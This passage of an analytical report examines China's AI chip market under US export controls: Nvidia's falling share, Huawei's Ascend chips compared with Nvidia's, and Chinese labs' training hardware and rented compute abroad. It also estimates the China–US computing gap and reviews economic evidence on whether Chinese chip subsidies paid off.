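| Before the US controls | About 95% | Not given | Jensen Huang |
| 2025 | 55% | Not given | Hutong Research |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | At least 47% | IDC |

Huang gave the first figure to the Associated Press, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Kok and colleagues quote the second from an analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm. IDC, a market research firm, gave Huawei 28% of the market in 2026, Alibaba's T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Smaller Chinese companies probably account for some of the rest.

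Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China in the first half of 2026, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier, according to an IDC report seen by Reuters and cited in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, which replaced about half of the lost Nvidia chips and probably less than half of their computing power.

It is unclear which Nvidia chips IDC counted in its 34% figure. Huang says Nvidia's share is effectively zero, and hardly any licensed H200s had arrived by July. IDC did not say whether its total includes the B200 and B300, which Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. If it does, the 34% includes smuggled chips. It may also include chips from earlier stocks or less powerful cards.

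The shares also count weak and strong chips equally. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) suggests that Chinese makers have gained most in less demanding work. IDC counted 1.016 million accelerators other than graphics processors (the type Nvidia sells), according to *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (Radar Digital, 2026). These made up about half the market, and Chinese companies dominate this segment.

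Zhang cites a TrendForce forecast that shipments of high-end AI chips in China will reach 5 million in 2026, up 83%. IDC's figures imply that about 2 million shipped in the first half, so about 3 million would have to ship in the second. That seems optimistic given the memory shortage, unless TrendForce counts more types of chip than IDC does.

### Ascend against Nvidia

Huawei's current chips are well behind the H200, which is itself two generations old. These are the manufacturers' own specifications:

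| Chip | 8-bit calculations a second, in quadrillions | Memory, gigabytes | Memory speed, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 | 144 | 4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 5 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | About 17 | 288 | 22 |

The Ascend is closest to the H200 in memory, which helps with inference because a model's speed often depends on how fast the chip can read its parameters. It is furthest behind in calculating speed, which matters more for training.

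Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its 1,024-chip system performs about 1 quintillion 8-bit calculations a second. Nvidia's Rubin rack performs about 1.2 quintillion with 72 chips, about one-fourteenth as many.

Huawei's approach uses more electricity and makes breakdowns more frequent. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that an earlier Huawei system with 384 chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable rack but drew 3.9 times as much electricity. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a system of 72 chips would have a failure about every 25 days, and one of 1,024 would have one about every 43 hours. Engineers can keep spare chips ready and save progress often, but both measures reduce the useful work a system does.

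At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei divided its next chip, the Ascend 960, into two versions and moved the training version's launch forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The 960, as Huawei described it in 2025, would match the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H200 about three years after the H200 began shipping. Huawei already cannot meet demand, so an earlier launch may not mean many more chips.

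### Which models China trains on its own chips

Running a trained model on Chinese chips has become fairly routine. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Volunteers and companies are helping through vLLM Ascend, an open-source project that adapts widely used inference software to Huawei's hardware. Tao reports that the project lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems, though this does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train the model.

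| Developer | Known training hardware |
|---|---|
| Huawei | About 6,000 Ascend chips for Pangu Ultra MoE, a large language model |
| iFlytek | Chinese hardware for Spark-X2.6, according to the Global Times |
| Zhipu | Ascend chips for GLM-Image, which generates images |
| DeepSeek | 2,048 Nvidia H800s for V3 |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Rented Nvidia chips abroad for at least some models |

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a later model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run and gone back to Nvidia for training. TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were moving training to clusters abroad that use Nvidia chips from the H100 and A100 families. A data center executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

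Huawei, iFlytek and Zhipu are all on the US Entity List. Companies that could still get Nvidia chips mostly trained on them, and the clearest cases of training on Chinese hardware come from companies that Washington had blacklisted. This is fairly good evidence that cutting companies off from Nvidia chips pushes them to use Chinese ones, although Huawei would have promoted its own products anyway. It also suggests that training on Chinese chips is possible but few companies with a choice prefer it.

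Larger domestic clusters could change this. In July 2026 Sugon, a Chinese server maker, started a system for 100,000 Chinese accelerators, which it says also uses Chinese storage and networking. The number of chips shows how large a job the system could attempt, but not whether a leading lab can keep such a job running for months.

### The shortage and the chips abroad

SMIC's capacity utilization rose from 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026 to 98% by November, which helps explain why buyers wait more than a year for the latest chips. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose. Cambricon's latest sales still fell short of expectations because chip supply had tightened (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Companies with too few customers would be unlikely to raise prices, so the chipmakers' problem is limited production rather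 than weak demand.

Chinese AI developers filled much of the gap by renting chips abroad. Hutong Research estimated that overseas data centers supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies before the US rule of November 2026. The Institute for Progress put the share at 23%. Neither figure comes from data center records, and many rental contracts are private.

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented capacity abroad to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped chips at a rate of 1.14 million a year, or 0.6 to 0.9 million H100-equivalents depending on the model and the precision. That growth of 1.8 million would have equalled two to three years of Huawei's output at that rate. If Washington refuses most licence applications, Chinese chipmakers will not be able to quickly replace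 the lost growth.

The global supply of computing power for rent was large enough to accommodate that growth. The 2026 analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were commercially available to rent. The 1 million that Chinese companies were projected to rent would be about 11% of that supply.

### How companies reacted to the November rule

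Tencent and Alibaba responded within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected delays to the company's own models and said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data center expansion. Both have reason to prepare investors for bad news, but such warnings can also push down a company's shares.

Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would have served ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

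Chinese chip designers were calmer in public. Biren said it had replaced the relevant foreign components and services with domestic or in-house ones, and it now has its chips made and packaged in China, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Biren had had three years to prepare, since Washington put it on the Entity List in 2023. Iluvatar CoreX said its operations were normal, and Enflame said it had a healthy backlog of orders and was developing chips with a domestic supply chain.

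Investors seemed less sure. On 25 November, shares in Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX fell to their lowest levels since the companies listed. These companies design chips but own no factories, and the rule makes foreign foundries harder to use, so more of them will have to compete for SMIC's advanced capacity. An analyst told Yicai that even companies with enough orders may have to reconsider when they can get their chips made and how many.

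By 1 December, shares in Chinese makers of chip equipment, packaging materials and parts for Huawei's systems had surged. Orient Securities reported that leading Chinese AI developers planned to adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster. According to an investment manager quoted by Yicai Global, Huawei can now make tens of thousands of Ascend 950 and 960 chips a month, and some investors expect it to pass 100,000 and perhaps reach several times that. These expectations come from people who invest in the sector, and they depend on memory chips and manufacturing yields that China does not yet have.

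### The computing gap with the United States

Estimates of China's computing power range from about 6% to over 40% of the US level, largely because they measure different things.

| Measure | United States | China | China relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center capacity, late 2026 | 56 gigawatts | Over 24 gigawatts | 43% |
| H100-equivalents, start of 2026 | About 15 million | About 2 million | 13% |
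| A leading AI data center | Colossus 2 | Huawei's Horinger | 7% |
| Share of AI chip supply by value, first half of 2026 | About 94% | 6% | 6% |

The comparison most favorable to China uses Everlyn and colleagues' count of each country's data center power capacity, which includes ordinary data centers and does not measure chip performance. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI but only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in September, so Horinger would have about 30% of its power. If the two estimates cover the same stage of construction, Horinger gets about a quarter as much computing power per watt as Colossus 2.

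Applying that ratio to the national figures would reduce China's 43% to about 10%. That is probably too low, because many Chinese data centers use Nvidia chips, but it shows how much of the disagreement could come from measuring electricity instead of calculations.

The second row of the table is based on an estimate in the 2026 rental analysis that American companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025, and on the assumption that three-quarters of them are in the United States. China's 2 million comes from Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, so an error in that estimate would change the total considerably. China's official capacity figure for June 2026 is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would add to either total, though their American owners can count them too.

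The most pessimistic figure for China, from Dadao Times Think Tank, counts chips by the seller's country, not by where they are located. An Nvidia chip in Shanghai counts as American supply, and Nvidia's high prices raise the American share further. The think tank also estimates that China accounts for 20–30% of world demand, so Chinese companies supply only a fraction of the chips China wants to buy.

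Smuggling, secrecy and different conversion methods add to the uncertainty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the wide range of estimates is a reason for Washington to require cloud companies to identify their customers. The United States clearly leads in very large AI data centers, at least. China has three of the world's 60 largest, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

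The outlook depends heavily on how fast Chinese production grows. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. IDC's figures broadly support this. The five Chinese companies IDC names shipped about 940,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. At that rate, if each accelerator equals half an H100, they would supply about 940,000 H100-equivalents a year, and annual output would have to double twice to exceed 3 million in 2028. The increase Huawei hopes for would make that possible, but CXMT's current HBM yields are too low to support it.

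China does much better in conventional memory and mature chips, where it can still buy more of the tools, than in HBM and 7-nanometre processors. That fits the view that restricting tools has slowed production. Customers have also shifted to Huawei, which fits the view that the controls have helped Chinese suppliers win orders. If CXMT's HBM yields approached SK Hynix's, that would suggest those orders could be starting to make up for the missing tools. Another sign would be a leading lab choosing Chinese chips to train its best model even though it could use Nvidia's.

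## Evidence on waste and returns

China makes accelerators and memory chips today that it did not make ten years ago. Economists disagree about whether they were worth the cost and how much of the credit belongs to subsidies or to US restrictions. In a June 2026 report, the OECD attributed nearly 60% of Chinese companies' recent gains in overseas market share to state support, according to the South China Morning Post. Zhu and Guo, the Beijing researchers who dispute the OECD's figures, argue that China's newer industries would lose little if Beijing withdrew all its subsidies.

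Both claims cover many industries, most of which never lost their American suppliers. In chips, any estimate of what subsidies achieved also has to account for the effects of US restrictions on access to technology.

### Why rising sales prove little

Subsidies raise a company's sales by lowering its costs, but export controls also raise them by removing foreign competitors. When the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, Huawei gained customers that grants had not brought it. It gained more when the Chinese government later put pressure on buyers.

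Guaranteed customers can matter a great deal to a young chip industry. The US military bought 72% of all integrated circuits produced in 1965, which let American companies learn to mass-produce them, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026). The paper also uses confidential industry data for 2004 to 2019 to estimate a learning rate of about 22%, which usually means that the cost of making a chip falls by that much each time a company's total past output doubles. After three doublings, the cost would be 47% (0.78³) of its starting level. A Chinese chip bought because Nvidia's is unavailable adds as much to the maker's production experience as one bought because a subsidy made it cheap.

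Subsidies and denial therefore reinforce each other, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a Chinese accelerator would have these yearly sales, in thousands (the figures are invented):

| | Without denial | With denial |
|---|---|---|
| Without subsidies | 10 | 20 |
| With subsidies | 25 | 100 |

A defender of subsidies can say that they added 80,000 sales (100,000 minus 20,000), and someone who credits denial can say that it added 75,000 (100,000 minus 25,000). These claims add up to 155,000, but sales rose by only 90,000. For Huawei or SMIC, outsiders can observe only the bottom-right figure, which is sales with both subsidies and denial.

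### What subsidies did before the controls

Studies of earlier years avoid part of this problem, because few Chinese companies had lost access to American technology by 2018. Since 2007, companies on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose the direct subsidies they receive. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, used these disclosures for all listed companies outside finance from 2007 to 2018, when total yearly subsidies rose from $4 billion to $29 billion. They estimated each company's productivity, meaning its sales relative to the workers, capital and materials it used, and compared it with that of others in the same industry. They checked whether more productive companies received larger subsidies and whether the subsidies made companies more productive.

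Subsidies tended to go to companies that were larger and more profitable but less productive, and their productivity then fell slightly further. Subsidies for research or new equipment had no significant effect on productivity, and the research subsidies did not raise research spending. Employment rose slightly in the year of the payment, but there were signs that it fell back the next year. Interviews in three eastern cities suggested one reason, which is that many companies pay brokers a commission to find and apply for subsidies, so a company can collect the money without changing its plans.

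In *Does Made in China 2025 Work for China?*, Branstetter and Li compared companies that the 2015 plan targeted with other companies, before and after the plan began. The targeted companies seemed to receive more innovation subsidies, but Branstetter and Li found little evidence that they did more research, filed more patents or became more productive or profitable. In *Picking winners in China*, Howell (2017) matched subsidized companies with similar unsubsidized ones and found that subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced companies' economic performance. Howell found no support for expecting a few of the companies to go on to produce very large benefits, which might have made the weaker economic performance acceptable to a government.

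Results can depend heavily on the method. Branstetter and colleagues cite conflicting studies of Innofund, a Chinese grant program for small technology companies. Guo, Guo and Jiang compared recipients with similar companies and found that the grants increased patents, exports and sales of new products. Wang, Li and Furman used the program's internal records to compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a grant, and found no gain in patents, survival or venture funding. The second design is more convincing because companies near the cutoff differ little except in whether they got the money.

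None of these studies is specific to chips, and productivity only partly measures the success of a policy meant to replace foreign suppliers. A factory that swaps an American etching machine for a less reliable Chinese one becomes less productive, even if Beijing wanted the swap. Still, Chinese companies supplied only 5.9% of the chip market in 2020, which fits the general finding.

### The cost to the whole economy

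The broadest estimate of waste comes from an International Monetary Fund paper, *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025). It adds up cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries, using listed companies' accounts and the land registry, and puts their cost at about 4% of GDP a year. It also models how these policies shift workers and capital between companies, and estimates that the resulting misallocation lowers the economy's productivity by about 1.2%.

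The 4% of GDP in support is largely a transfer, since companies receive what taxpayers, banks and city governments give up. The 1.2% is a real loss, equal to roughly 1.7 trillion yuan of output in 2025. Chip support was roughly 0.12% of GDP around 2020, or about 3% of the support the IMF researchers count, so chips can explain only a small part of the loss unless chip money was spent far more wastefully than the rest.

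They also find that subsidies tend to cause excess production. That could well apply to mature chips or to data centers that stood idle, but Chinese producers of advanced chips cannot meet demand.

Imitation between cities is another source of waste. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* summarises work by Fang, Li and Lu, who found that companies had lower revenue, profits and productivity in cities that copied other cities' industrial policies. Cities did better when they supported industries where they already had some strength. This finding also covers all industries, but it fits the difference between Shanghai, which has foundries and engineers, and the Wuhan district that backed HSMC.

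Guidance funds, which are state investment funds meant to draw private money into favoured industries, may also have trouble attracting the best managers. In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Colonnelli, Li and Liu asked managers of Chinese private equity and venture capital firms to rate invented profiles of possible investors. The managers had reason to answer honestly because their ratings were used to match them with real investors. On average, they disliked investors with government ties, and those at the best-performing firms disliked them most. If the same is true in the chip industry, state money will tend to end up with weaker managers.

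### Returns in the chip industry

Goldberg and colleagues studied chips specifically, and their results are more favorable to Beijing. They counted the support policies governments announced between 2010 and 2022, and they also used a model that infers subsidies when a country's chip costs are lower than wages, technology and experience would explain. By both measures, China's support was comparable to other countries' once they adjusted for the size of its market.

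This seems to contradict OECD (2026) figures, which show Chinese companies in 15 industries receiving three to eight times as much support, relative to revenue, as companies in OECD countries. Chinese chip companies also received far more support relative to revenue than the world average. Much of the difference arises because Goldberg and colleagues compare subsidies with the size of the chip market, while the OECD compares them with companies' revenue. China buys a huge share of the world's chips but makes far fewer, so a subsidy that is ordinary relative to the market can be very large relative to producers' sales. The policy database also leaves out most of the Chinese government's financial support, as Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge. Revenue is the better comparison for judging value for money because it relates the support to what the companies produced.

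State shareholdings are the hardest part to judge. OECD (2022) slides define below-market equity returns as those consistently below what private investors would demand. The OECD looked for such returns at the Chinese chip companies SMIC, Hua Hong, JCET and Tsinghua Unigroup. TechNode reported in 2019 that Unigroup had received the most government support of any company in the sample. Unigroup later entered bankruptcy proceedings.

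Across industries, profitability tends to fall as the state's share of a company rises, according to 2005–2022 data in the OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies*. Without grants and cheap loans, the average return on equity at companies with large state holdings would have been negative, though this calculation ignores how companies would have behaved differently without the money. Preliminary OECD estimates suggest that the subsidies, more than state ownership itself, explain why these companies are less productive. A state fund that invested at arm's length might therefore do less harm than one whose investments came with grants and cheap credit.

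Zhu and Guo cite SMIC as evidence that dependence on subsidies is fading. Its subsidies fell from more than 300% of net profit in 2018 to 22% in 2025. The 2025 figure seems to cover only the grants that SMIC lists as one-off gains, and counting all the government funding in its accounts would raise it to 48%. Even on the narrower measure, subsidies grew from 1.1 billion yuan to about 1.6 billion. They fell as a share of profit because profit grew much faster, while US controls were sending Chinese customers to SMIC. The company may have reduced its dependence on subsidies by relying more on the business that those controls bring it.

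Zhu and Guo also report that subsidies to listed companies in all industries peaked at 227 billion yuan in 2022 and had fallen to 176 billion by 2025. Unless chip companies were a large exception, more generous grants probably don't explain their growth after the October 2022 controls.

### What the controls did to Chinese companies

The effect of the US controls is hard to measure because Washington chose which companies to target. It put Huawei and YMTC on the Entity List partly because they were so capable, so a simple comparison with unlisted companies would mix the effect of the controls with that of the companies' existing strengths. Beijing then gave several of the targeted companies more help, which further complicates the comparison.

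*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, follows American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including ones that the controls did not target. They did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries, and their profits and employment fell. The study is not limited to chips, but it shows that many unlisted Chinese companies also lost suppliers, which makes them a poor comparison group for listed ones.

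Studies of listed companies leave out Huawei, the most important company in China's chip effort, because its shares are not publicly traded. Its accounts give some idea of how the controls affected a targeted company. Revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, the first full year after TSMC stopped supplying it, partly because the controls had also forced Huawei to sell its Honor phone business. Huawei responded by raising research spending from 142 billion yuan in 2020 to 161 billion in 2022, or from 16% to 25% of revenue.

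Comparing China's two main memory makers, YMTC and CXMT, could roughly separate the effect of US restrictions from that of state funding. Big Fund II backed both with similar sums in 2023, but the US had put only YMTC on the Entity List. YMTC plans to buy up to 70% of the tools for its next factory from Chinese suppliers. If CXMT's share turned out to be much lower, US restrictions on YMTC would be the likely reason. Their profits would be weaker evidence, since the same memory shortage raised prices for both.

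The controls also deprive Chinese chipmakers of chances to learn from foreign companies. Goldberg and colleagues found strong signs that chipmakers learn from companies in other countries. They suggest that the knowledge spreads through shared customers, equipment suppliers and engineers who change employers, although their data cannot confirm this. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all had access to American know-how as allies. Chinese companies now learn more from domestic orders and less from foreign partners, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

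The evidence fits the view that subsidies built factories and suppliers that Chinese customers had limited use for until US controls left them with few alternatives. Without the subsidies, SMIC would have had much less capacity to offer when those customers needed it.

### When poor returns are acceptable

Even if its chip spending loses money, Beijing can defend it as insurance by saying that domestic suppliers would limit the damage if foreign ones became unavailable. Goldberg and colleagues find that governments in many countries cite national security and resilience as reasons for supporting their chip industries.

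On average, the spending is worth its cost if

C < p × L × s

C is the yearly cost, p is the chance of a cut-off in any given year, L is the damage a cut-off would do if China had no suppliers of its own, and s is the share of that damage that Chinese suppliers would prevent.

Suppose C is 0.12% of GDP, the rough total for chip support around 2020. If a cut-off would cost 3% of GDP and domestic suppliers would prevent 30% of the damage, they would save 0.9% of GDP. The spending would then pay for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off were above 0.12 ÷ 0.9, or 13%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

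| Damage from a cut-off, share of GDP | Suppliers prevent 10% | Suppliers prevent 30% | Suppliers prevent 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never worthwhile | 40% | 24% |
| 3% | 40% | 13% | 8% |
| 5% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Each percentage in the last three columns is how likely a cut-off would have to be each year, at minimum, to justify the cost. If a cut-off did the same damage each year for three years, these percentages would fall to a third of the values shown. A cautious government might also pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, as most people do when they buy insurance.

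The United States has added restrictions nearly every year since 2018, but most covered a narrow set of products. That record suggests a high probability of a cut-off (p) mainly for products where the loss (L) would be much smaller. A cut-off of nearly all foreign chips would do far more damage and is much less likely. China is already cut off from EUV machines, so p is 1 and spending on a domestic version is no longer insurance. Beijing has to decide whether a Chinese machine would be worth more than it costs to develop.

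The true cost is also uncertain. The 0.12% figure leaves out most local equity investment and the losses of companies that have to use worse chips, but part of that figure is a transfer within China.

The insurance argument is weakest on how much protection the spending provides. HSMC never made a chip, so it provided none, and insurance can't justify its funding however likely a cutoff is. Insurance can excuse a low return at SMIC, which does make chips, but the protection SMIC provides is incomplete. Its advanced production lines depend on foreign lithography machines, so a US-led ban on spare parts and servicing could stop those lines just when China needed them.

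Stockpiling is an alternative to building a domestic industry, and may well be cheaper for spare parts. It suits AI chips less well because they become outdated within a few years. China also could not wait for a cut-off before starting to build its own suppliers, since making chips well takes years of experience.

Self-reliance policies can also affect how likely the US is to impose the restrictions they guard against. American officials cited Made in China 2025 as a grievance when they started the trade war, so the drive for self-reliance may have made restrictions more likely. However, once Chinese companies can replace a product, the US has less to gain from withholding it.

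### Protection and the pressure to improve

A company whose customers cannot leave has less reason to improve. If a chip protected from competition improved by 25% a year and an exposed one by 35%, the protected chip would be about a third weaker after five years, even if they started equal. Protection would then become more expensive and less effective each year as insurance against US controls.

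This has happened in other Chinese industries. For years Beijing required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese partners, usually state-owned ones. According to the OECD, the state-owned partners earned above-average profits on the cars these ventures sold, but earned little and sometimes lost money on their own brands. In shipbuilding, Branstetter and colleagues cite a study by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, who found that subsidies greatly increased China's output and market share but led to little innovation or long-term profit.

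Telecoms equipment is a counterexample. China Telecom and China Unicom buy equipment through their state-owned parent companies, which earn a fee of up to 3% of the contract for domestic equipment but no more than 1% for imports. By 2023, Huawei and ZTE had made 89% of China's 5G base stations. Yet Huawei also became a leading supplier abroad, where it had to compete for customers. South Korea also protected its home market for chips, and its companies reached the technological frontier with help from many American partners.

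Protection thus seems to do less harm when companies still face strong competition somewhere. Chinese accelerator designers compete with one another, but the chip shortage weakens that competition because buyers who wait more than a year will accept whatever is available. SMIC has even less competition in 7-nanometre production. For now, shortages of tools and memory probably hold these companies back more than complacency does. Complacency would become a bigger danger if supply caught up with demand while Beijing still kept Nvidia out.

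Beijing already has records that could settle much of this. Researchers could measure what state funding achieved by comparing chip companies that narrowly won it with those that narrowly missed it, as the study of Innofund did. They would need purchasing records from before and after each US measure, for both restricted products and similar unrestricted ones, to isolate the effect of US restrictions. Sales outside China would show whether protected companies are keeping up, since foreign buyers can still choose Nvidia.
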